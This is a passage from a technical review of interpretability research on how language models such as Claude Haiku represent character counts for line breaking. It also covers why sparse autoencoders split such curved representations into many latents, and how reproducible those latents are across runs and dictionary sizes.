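This equals 1 at θ = 0, falls to zero at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. It does not stay at zero after 72 degrees because a few broad waves cannot cancel each other everywhere outside the peak.

Haiku shows the same pattern, which the team calls ringing. The vector for a count is similar to its neighbours, points partly away from counts somewhat further off, and is slightly similar again to counts beyond those. This pattern appears in the average activations, the probes and the latents' decoder directions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

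Gurnee and colleagues call the rippled curve optimal, which is true if the goal is to reproduce that pattern of similarity in a few dimensions. They do not show that training optimizes for this. Cosine waves do fit the real curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

Part of the mismatch arises because Haiku does not represent counts evenly. Both the latents and the probes for higher counts have wider receptive fields. The team compares this to number perception in animals, which also becomes coarser for larger numbers, but does not test what causes the widening in Haiku.

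The way Haiku counts may explain why latents cover more characters at high counts. Attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, do most of the counting. A typical counting head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by four, the average token length in characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Errors in this estimate would tend to accumulate as the line grows. If the curve also advances less per character at high counts, latents that cover equal lengths of the curve will cover more characters there, as with the years in GPT-2.

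Each head in the first layer writes almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues set the activation's components in it to zero at one early layer, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the components made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed them otherwise. This kind of test can mislead because a subspace may also contain other information. Gurnee and colleagues consider this unlikely here because the count is present on almost every token, which leaves little room for other features to share the space.

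They then replaced one count with another in the passage about aluminum by subtracting the average activation at 42 characters and adding the average for the new count. They did this at three neighbouring layers and on the last two tokens to keep the counts consistent. The replacement altered whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part. These results are better evidence for a usable scale than the experiments on the 3D model, in which Miao and colleagues faded out one latent at a time, because each new activation corresponds to a real count and everything else about the token stays the same.

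Understanding the counting mechanism also helps predict errors. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs. When the team inserted "@@" into the passage without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well, and Haiku no longer predicted the break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

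### How attention heads find the margin

To find the margin, Haiku compares the current count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head makes such comparisons by computing a score for each pair of tokens:

s = (W_Q a) · (W_K b)

Here a is the activation at the current token, b is the activation at an earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. The vector W_Q a is called the query and W_K b the key. The higher the score, the more the head copies from the earlier token. Here the earlier token is a line break, so a contains the current count and b contains the width of the line that ended there. Haiku has a separate curve for these widths.

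The two curves are poorly aligned at first. In the archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After multiplication by the matrices of what they call a boundary head, the highest similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly below the width. The head in effect rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset. A random head from the same layer produced almost no alignment.

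A boundary head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. If the model represented the count and the width along straight lines, the attention score would essentially be their product. A count of 42 on a line of 50 would score 2,100, while a count of 45 on a line of 60 would score 2,700, although the second line has more space left. If the model represented them on a circle, rotating one and taking its dot product with the other would give a score that peaks at a chosen difference between their angles. This requires a curve that a linear map can slide along itself. Gurnee and colleagues show that the curve built from cosine waves has this property, which most curves with such strong bends lack.

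The output of one boundary head is not enough to determine how much space is left, because it can be similar for different amounts, such as 5 and 17 characters. Haiku uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs vary most over different ranges, and their sum forms a curve for the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions contain 92% of the curve's variance. Removing or replacing this curve had the same effect on line breaks as the earlier interventions on the count.

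In the model's late layers, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time. The model's errors in guessing the next word account for some of the failures.

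### The same step in terms of latents

The team originally found this mechanism through the latents. In the passage about aluminum, the most important latent on the key side was active after lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important one on the query side was active at counts of 35 to 50. To write the whole step in this way, one replaces each activation by its reconstruction. Let fₚ and dₚ be the activities and decoder directions of the count latents, and g_q and e_q those of the width latents. The part of the score that depends on the count and the width is then approximately

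s ≈ Σₚ Σ_q fₚ g_q (W_Q dₚ) · (W_K e_q)

The last product is a fixed number for each pair of latents, and it determines how strongly that pair raises or lowers the head's score. The rotation is now a table of these numbers, and the largest entries are for pairs in which the width latent's range lies slightly above the count latent's range.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the two descriptions are dual, meaning they are two ways of looking at one object. Apart from reconstruction error, the ten activities completely describe the model's representation of the count, and a position on the curve describes it too. The formula extends the equivalence from the representation to the computation. They expect such structures will often have both a global description and a set of local approximations, but they consider the curve simpler here and call the added complexity of the fragmented description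 a "complexity tax".

The case for duality is strong for the ten latents together but much weaker for any one of them. A latent's activity rises and then falls across its range, so the same activity can correspond to two different counts, and only the neighbouring latents show which is correct. The formula would also hold for any other tiling that reconstructed the curve equally well. However, dictionaries of different sizes gave similar receptive fields, which is some evidence in favour of the individual latents. The interventions cannot settle the matter because they acted on the whole subspace and would have given the same result however a dictionary had divided the curve.

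### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Larger models were not always better at predicting the line breaks. The largest GPT-2 model was right 19.7% of the time, while the smaller Pythia 410M was right 63.8% of the time. The models that did well generally had smooth, ordered curves for the count. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components explained 97.1% of the variance between the average activations, so its curve needs fewer dimensions than Haiku's.

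Sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B again had latents that were each active over a limited range of character counts. One latent in Llama peaked at around 62 characters, and the peaks of the 20 most count-sensitive latents covered almost the whole line. When T-Tech projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions, the curve barely changed. This test is weaker than the one on Haiku because it shows only that the directions span the curve's subspace, whereas Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the latents' actual activities. T-Tech also made no interventions.

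*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. At a line width of 150 characters, the model's line breaks missed the correct position by an average of 7.6 characters. Removing the three main components of the count curve at layer 5 raised the error to 22.5, and removing three random directions had no effect. The paper also defines a helix by training probes for its three coordinates. Removing those three directions made little difference on lines of up to 150 characters. So a probe can find directions that reveal the count but that the model can do without, and the helix is not quite the structure that Llama uses.

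In another experiment, the team trained Llama to bring its count representation closer to an ideal shape, without training it on the correct line breaks. Over widths of up to 300 characters, training toward a helix reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 8.2 for a circle and 8.4 for an evenly spaced line. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the count clearer in any form. These results do not show that a straight line would be sufficient, because the model can still use the curve's other dimensions when only one coordinate is trained.

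The comparison between two curves also appears in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads that track how much of the sentence is left. One has its largest output early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. The model also uses these heads when it has to infer a length from earlier examples, such as a series of random strings of equal length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model ended the next string at about the shorter length.

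In these heads, too, the positions and target lengths lie on curves that line up when the numbers match, and the similarities show ringing. Dunefsky and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in haikus, DNA sequences and text tables. Two of the three researchers also worked on the study of the Haiku model, so the result is not fully independent, but it does not rely on a sparse autoencoder. Overlapping ranges can therefore arise among the network's own components. But these ranges divide the distance to the end, so they are not evidence for the particular borders of the ten count latents.

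### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structures in two Gemma models and in Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables and the order of magnitude of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three components to reach that level. Orders of magnitude needed four or five and showed no clear sequence, though a probe could partly recover them.

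Bassi and Tomar regard the first two cases as replications of the curve in Haiku. But if one component holds nearly all the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, which the Haiku study argues against for long counts. The main component for brackets may also largely separate text outside brackets from text inside them, because in the smaller Gemma model depth 0 has a distinct direction while the directions for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. The probes for bracket depth were right on about 99% of their training examples but only 53% to 57% of new ones.

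The latents varied just as much. For bracket depth in the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 most relevant latents had peak activity more than three times their mean, and some peaked at particular depths. For orders of magnitude, 12 of 20 met the same criterion, but their activity changed erratically from one value to the next. Selective latents are therefore not enough to show that an ordered curve lies beneath them.

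Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between values. Qwen's indentation heads had the strongest effect and kept the values in order, as the boundary heads in Haiku do. Qwen had no public sparse autoencoder, so they could not check whether latents tile the same representation. Their interventions tested only whether a probe could still read the value, not whether the model's output changed.

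### When the curve becomes useful

Most of these studies examine models after training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small model while it learned to break lines at one fixed width. The curve for the count emerged fairly suddenly, as the model began to predict breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it did more and more damage as the curve formed and approached its final shape, making the model less likely to predict a break.

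The timing makes it less likely that the curve is an unused by-product, but it does not show how the model uses the curve. A model given text of only one line width would not have to rotate the character count onto a second curve. It could learn to detect the range of counts just before the margin, and a latent for that range would then match a distinction the model makes.

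## Why a sparse autoencoder divides a curve into pieces

Haiku's crosscoder was trained only to lower the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, without any explicit objective to divide character counts into ranges. Both the error and the penalty tend to be lower when several latents share a curve. A circle is the simplest curve for showing this, because both terms can be calculated exactly.

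### A circle with n latents

Suppose a feature takes values all around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, each value equally often. An autoencoder has n latents for it, with decoder directions spaced evenly around the circle. Neighbouring directions are 2π/n radians apart, so every point lies within an angle a = π/n of its nearest direction. Assume the encoder is ideal and gives each point the best possible activations. The calculations below illustrate the mechanism under these assumptions and do not describe any particular trained autoencoder.

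Start with the case where only one latent is active at a time. For a point at an angle θ from the latent's direction, the best reconstruction is the point's projection onto that direction, which has length cos θ. The squared error is then sin²θ, and its average over the arc from −a to a is

mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

Two active latents can remove this error completely, because any point between two neighbouring directions is a sum of the two with positive activities. The cost is a larger penalty. For a point at an angle φ from the midpoint between the directions, the two activities add up to cos φ / cos a. This equals 1 at either direction, where one latent is enough, and is highest halfway between them. The average around the circle is

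mean total activity = tan(a)/a

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Mean squared error with one active | Mean total activity with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.01 |

The total activity cannot fall below 1, because the lengths of the parts must add up to at least the length of the whole. Adding latents therefore keeps helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts. When a is small, the error in the third column and the excess over 1 in the fourth are both about a²/3, so doubling the number of latents cuts each to about a quarter. With λ = 0.1, the loss for exact reconstruction is 0.127 with 4 latents, 0.105 with 8 and 0.101 with 24, and it cannot fall below 0.1 with any number of latents.

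A trained encoder is more constrained than this ideal one. In the basic design, a latent's activity on the circle is proportional to cos θ − t, where t is a threshold, or zero if that is negative. The activity fades towards the ends of the latent's arc, so neighbouring arcs have to overlap to reconstruct the points between them. Theoretical neuroscientists found the same pattern before anyone trained autoencoders on language models. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes a form of clustering in which an input can belong partly to several clusters. Its optimal solution for a circle is a set of overlapping local receptive fields, which become truncated cosines in the limit of many units. This clustering method has a different objective from a sparse autoencoder, so tiling is not peculiar to the sparse autoencoder's loss.

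### When extra latents stop helping

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extends the argument from circles to any set of activations, again with an ideal encoder. If two latents with different directions are active on one data point, a single latent pointing at that point could reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. With unlimited latents, a dictionary with a separate latent for every point can therefore reach the lowest possible loss. Points on the same ray from the autoencoder's offset, c, can share a latent, because only its activity has to differ. The number of useful latents thus depends on how many rays the data occupy.

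This explains why a curve splits and some other shapes do not. If a quantity varies along a straight line through the offset, one latent is enough, or two pointing in opposite directions, however unevenly the values cluster. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. On a circle, each value lies on a different ray from the offset. A straight line that misses the offset also crosses a continuous range of rays, so it can split too.

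Dorrell also derives a stopping rule. In the notation used here, an extra latent cannot lower the loss once every point is within λ/2 of its reconstruction. On the circle, when two neighbouring latents are active, this distance is λ/(2 cos a), which is above λ/2 for every finite number of latents. With an ideal encoder, the splitting would never end, although the gains would soon be too small to matter in practice.

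The same reasoning applies to unrelated features. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features, each at strength 1. Two latents reconstruct it with a total activity of 2, while one latent for the combination does so with only √2, or about 1.41. A large enough dictionary would therefore have latents for combinations of unrelated features. Real dictionaries are much too small to cover most combinations, but a lower loss does not guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's features.

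Noise can also cause splitting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) gives the example of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Their centres are 2 units from the origin on opposite sides, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and an autoencoder with only two latents learned this solution for penalties between about 1 and 3.

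That dictionary leaves most of the data unexplained. The mean squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from the spread of the clouds and 4 from the position of the centres. Latents on the line through the centres can remove at most 5 of the 104. The rival dictionary had 1,000 latents, with encoder directions drawn at random from a scaled copy of the same two clouds. Its decoder directions matched the encoder directions, and all the latents shared one threshold. Its total loss was lower at every penalty tested, up to the point where the two latents were almost never active. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the random directions were not fitted to particular data points. Autoencoders trained with many latents also ended up using many of them.

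Even if a weekday such as Tuesday is a separate feature, a larger dictionary may still divide it if its activations form a cloud around one direction. Splitting lowers the loss whenever activations spread over many directions, whether the spread encodes a value or is only noise, so continued splitting does not show that a feature is continuous.

### Features that vary in strength

Every point on the circle was equally far from the origin. Michaud and colleagues then compared shapes with and without variation in that distance, using a penalty of λ = 0.1. On hollow hyperspheres, which generalise the surface of a ball to more dimensions, the autoencoders could use very large numbers of latents, and in the higher dimensions the loss was still falling at 10,000. For hyperspheres of dimension 6 to 8, it fell roughly as n^−0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, so each doubling lowered it by about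 3%. Slow progress is to be expected on such surfaces, because halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes about 64 times as many latents on a six-dimensional surface, compared with about twice as many on a circle.

When the points instead lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a feature with d dimensions. Michaud and colleagues think these latents act as coordinate axes, with one for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. A two-dimensional feature would then use four latents at right angles, however many more were available. The loss also plateaued with JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent's activity stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps to its full value.

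This plateau seems to come from the trained encoder, because an ideal encoder would not produce it. Points at different distances can lie on the same ray, so in Dorrell's theory variation in distance neither adds nor removes rays, and finer tilings would still lower the penalty. Michaud and colleagues do not explain how the trained encoder causes the plateau, but a simple geometric argument may.

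Suppose that a latent is active wherever the activation extends further than a threshold t in the latent's direction. For a point at distance r and angle θ, this means

r cos θ > t

On a circle of fixed radius, a suitable t gives an arc of any width up to the whole circle. When r varies, the same threshold gives a wider arc at larger r, so a threshold that tiles the circle neatly at one strength does not do so at another. With t = 0.45, the latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction at r = 0.5, and within 77 degrees at r = 2. Among 24 evenly spaced latents, about three would be active on a weak instance of the feature and about ten on a strong instance with the same value.

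A latent is active on the same arc at every distance only when t = 0, and that arc is half the circle. Four latents at right angles with thresholds of zero reconstruct every point exactly, whatever its distance. Their total activity averages 1.27 times the distance, as in the first row of the table. Finer tiling could reduce the penalty by at most about a fifth, and fixed thresholds prevent most of that reduction.

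The argument depends on the encoder's design. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of what the other latents do. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active latents, so whether a latent is active also depends on the others. The TopK encoder defined in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) has no offset, so doubling an activation doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The arc that each latent covers could therefore stay equally narrow at every strength. If the argument is right, TopK autoencoders should keep tiling a feature of varying strength after ReLU autoencoders have stopped, but Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK autoencoders.

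Plots of the weekday manifold in Llama 3.1 8B fit this expectation. Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the manifold by which latent was most active at each point. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while latents from autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty were separated by flat boundaries. The shape of the region where a latent is most active therefore depends partly on the choice of encoder.

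### Common curves against rare features

A latent that refines the tiling of a curve is not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues worried that large dictionaries might spend most of their latents on a few common manifolds and miss rare features. To analyse this, they adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features:

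loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on inputs that contain it. The nᵢ must add up to the dictionary size N, and the best dictionary uses the assignment with the lowest total loss.

Two exponents determine the result. α measures how quickly features become rarer, with the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^−(1+α). β measures how quickly extra latents lower the loss on a single feature, with L(n) = n^−β for n latents. When β is small, tiling a feature with more latents keeps reducing its loss even after many already cover it.

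If α is smaller than β, the gains from further tiling shrink faster than the frequencies of the remaining features, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would represent only about five times as many features.

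One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, each needing only one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, and nearly all of the other latents, about 97 million, went to the manifold.

A rough calculation helps explain this. Relative to the manifold's frequency, the nth latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β), and a first latent for the discrete feature of rank i lowers it by i^−1.5. The best assignment of latents makes these two gains equal. With β = 0.05, the value from the hyperspheres, and n = 97 million, this happens at a rank of about 2.9 million. The 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the loss by almost nothing, but the next undiscovered feature is so rare that a latent for it would lower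 the loss even less.

The simulation shows what the loss would favour under these assumptions. The assumption that each latent serves a single feature is generous to the autoencoder, because it rules out latents for combinations of features even though the penalty can favour them too. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that real latents do not always serve only one feature.

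### Whether real dictionaries have this problem

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two sparse autoencoders by how often each was active. Both autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in the autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with about 32,000. They take this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, if latents correspond to features one to one.

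That reading does not fit their own model, which requires α to be positive. If frequency falls as i^−(1+α), slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. The frequencies of the latents may also poorly reflect those of the features, since tiling turns one common feature into many rarer latents. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses exponents from language-model scaling laws and gives values of α from 0.07 to 0.34.

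β depends on the manifold's geometry. For hollow hyperspheres it is 0.05, below even the lowest of these estimates of α, which would put real dictionaries in the bad regime. A manifold on which the loss soon levels off behaves as if β were very large, and would do no harm. Michaud and colleagues regard this plateau as probably the best argument against the worry, because features in real networks do seem to vary in strength, as in the cone-shaped arrangement of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

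They add that they do not know what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions. Haiku's count curve does this, and its ten local latents do not follow the pattern of paired axes from the toy experiments. But ten latents out of 10 million is far less than the accumulation in the simulation.

Decoder directions offer another check. If thousands of latents crowded onto a single curve in a few dimensions, many of them should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in a dictionary of about 262,000 and found that every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these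 pairs responded to single digits or single letters. The team had no firm explanation, but wondered whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold there until two latents came so close that training eliminated one.

This makes massive crowding on a simple curve unlikely in those dictionaries, but it doesn't rule out moderate tiling. A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so a circle could hold 25 evenly spaced latents without any pair exceeding that similarity, and a surface of higher dimension could hold many more. In the image model Inception-v1, a larger fraction of latents had very similar neighbours, but these could be duplicates. Two identical latents that split one activity incur the same penalty as a single latent, so the loss does little to prevent duplication.

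Michaud and colleagues say they have not resolved whether real autoencoders are in the bad regime. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) later analysed 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, in *The Geometric Wall*. For each layer, they measured how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew, and compared this rate with the dimension and curvature of the layer's activations. Dimension and curvature predicted the rate for blocks of layers left out of the fit better than layer depth did.

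In real layers, dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the team also trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. For manifolds of at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in the rate of improvement, and curvature for 9%. For the error that remained at the largest size, 4,096 latents, curvature accounted for 51% of the variance and dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. Larger dictionaries therefore keep improving reconstruction when the manifold is curved and has many dimensions.

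The study by Zaher and colleagues does not settle the question about rare features, because it covers all the activations at a layer as one manifold, whereas β describes a single feature. Also, in the model of Michaud and colleagues, the total loss falls at a rate set by the smaller of α and β, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which regime a dictionary is in.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

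The toy experiments produced two kinds of solution, a ring of narrow latents and a small set of axes. Bhalla and colleagues give definitions for finding both in real models. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions. An autoencoder captures it to precision ε if one fixed group of at most k latents can reconstruct every point to within ε by changing only their activities. By this definition, a circle needs two latents, although a single number gives the position on it, and a helix needs three.

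When more than k latents share a manifold, the autoencoder can use different groups of them at different points. Bhalla and colleagues count two such patterns, shattering and dilution, as forms of tiling. In shattering, different latents are active on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap, so a longer curve needs more latents. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. These sets overlap heavily, but no group of k latents accounts for the whole manifold. Haiku's count latents seem closer to shattering, since only two or three are active at a time.

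They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It mainly requires the dictionary to contain k latents whose decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace. The reconstruction error must also be small, and the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle this limit is 1/3, so directions must be at least 71 degrees apart, and for a curve in six dimensions the minimum is about 85 degrees. Under these conditions, an idealised encoder would capture the manifold with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error.

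These conditions are demanding. A dictionary that tiles a circle with eight latents already violates them, because its neighbouring directions are only 45 degrees apart. The idealised encoder is also more powerful than a real one, because it searches for suitable latents one after another, while a sparse autoencoder computes all activities in a single step. The proof also allows negative activities. If activities must be zero or more, two perpendicular latents can reach only a quarter of a circle around the offset, which is why the axes in the toy experiments came in opposite pairs. The theorem describes dictionaries in which capture would work, but it doesn't establish whether training produces them.

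Bhalla and colleagues built an artificial data set from 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and straight segments. They placed each manifold in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

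To test how well the autoencoders captured each manifold, the team picked a few latents whose decoder directions best spanned it, removed all the others, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the remaining reconstruction explained. The score was highest when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the manifolds were shattered across latents that also represented other manifolds. With many more, individual latents lost their specificity through dilution.

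Four active latents cannot have captured four manifolds exactly, because most of these shapes need two or more coordinates each. The peak is therefore the best of several imperfect results. The experiment still shows that changing only the number of active latents can lead to different regimes on the same data.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained autoencoders of five designs on the activations at layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They kept the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance and applied the same test to manifolds for concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. If an autoencoder had captured the temperature curve, a handful of latents could have rebuilt it. But on average over manifolds and designs, the explained variance kept rising as the number of latents went well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which is the evidence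 for dilution in real dictionaries.

Good reconstruction did not require capture. As the team added latents one by one, the reconstructed curve built up from nearly straight segments, each covering a local region, much as in Haiku.

A latent can cover several separate stretches of a curve. Llama's representation of years forms a helix, and Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents of each autoencoder against the year. Most autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active once every ten years. A helix that makes one turn per decade would explain the last-digit latents, since years with the same last digit would lie above one another on the same side. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the region where a ReLU latent is active is always a single convex block of activation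 space, but the data inside that block need not be connected. A latent that is local in activation space can therefore be active for 1987, 1997 and 2007 but inactive for the years between.

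## In what senses the division is arbitrary

Calling such a division arbitrary could mean three things. Another division might describe the curve equally well. The number of pieces might depend on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Or the borders might come from the autoencoder's training objective rather than from the network under study. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, if the objective always favoured the same borders, every training run would produce them, but researchers would learn little about the network from them.

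On an idealised circle, how arbitrary the division is depends on how the feature's values are distributed. Suppose seven evenly spaced latents cover a circle whose values are spread evenly. Rotating all the latents together leaves the average loss unchanged, so the position of the borders depends only on the random starting weights. Now suppose the activations lie in seven tight bunches, like idealised weekdays. If each latent points at a bunch, the reconstruction is exact and the total activity is 1, the lowest possible value. If each bunch instead lies halfway between two latents, exact reconstruction takes a total activity of 1.11. One division now has a lower loss than all its rotations, although the objective and the number of latents have not changed.

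### Different random seeds

Researchers can look for other divisions by retraining the same autoencoder from different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order for both, so only the random seed differed. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one with the highest possible average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

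Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents had convincing labels. One label, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, but the latent's partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So even a latent with a good label might not appear in a second run.

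Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. Around 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and around 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The agreement is higher than in Pythia, but the models and dictionary sizes differed, and this test ignored encoder directions.

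The unstable latents, which hardly ever reappeared, also mattered less. Removing a set of them did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a set of stable latents a quarter the size. The unstable latents' labels often concerned fragments of words or punctuation. Yet together these latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same region.

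In a test on artificial data, sparse autoencoders could find a plane but not the particular directions within it. The data was created from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were independent, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across training runs, latents for the independent directions reappeared almost every time, while those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

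A circular feature also occupies a plane, so this is a plausible model of how runs could disagree about a curve. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, far too many for a single curve. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

Both studies may also miss the kind of disagreement that matters most for a curve, which is disagreement about where to divide it. The threshold cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If four latents are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. Two such dictionaries would therefore fully pass the decoder test, even if each latent in one pointed exactly at a border between two latents in the other.

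### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit consists of simpler ones). They tested completeness on GPT-2 autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 latents to 98,304, by adding latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it probably supplies information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller autoencoder probably already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

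*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method by Bussmann and Leask, compares its two smallest dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger one, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, and adding these one at a time improved the reconstruction in 628 cases. Of the 879 that did have a close match, 598 made the reconstruction worse when added. A larger dictionary thus covers new subjects and also redivides old ones. Only the extra latents that redivide old subjects are evidence of arbitrary borders.

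To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It expressed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. They conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are compounds favoured by the sparsity penalty, such as a single latent for blue squares. The decompositions are far from complete, since the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

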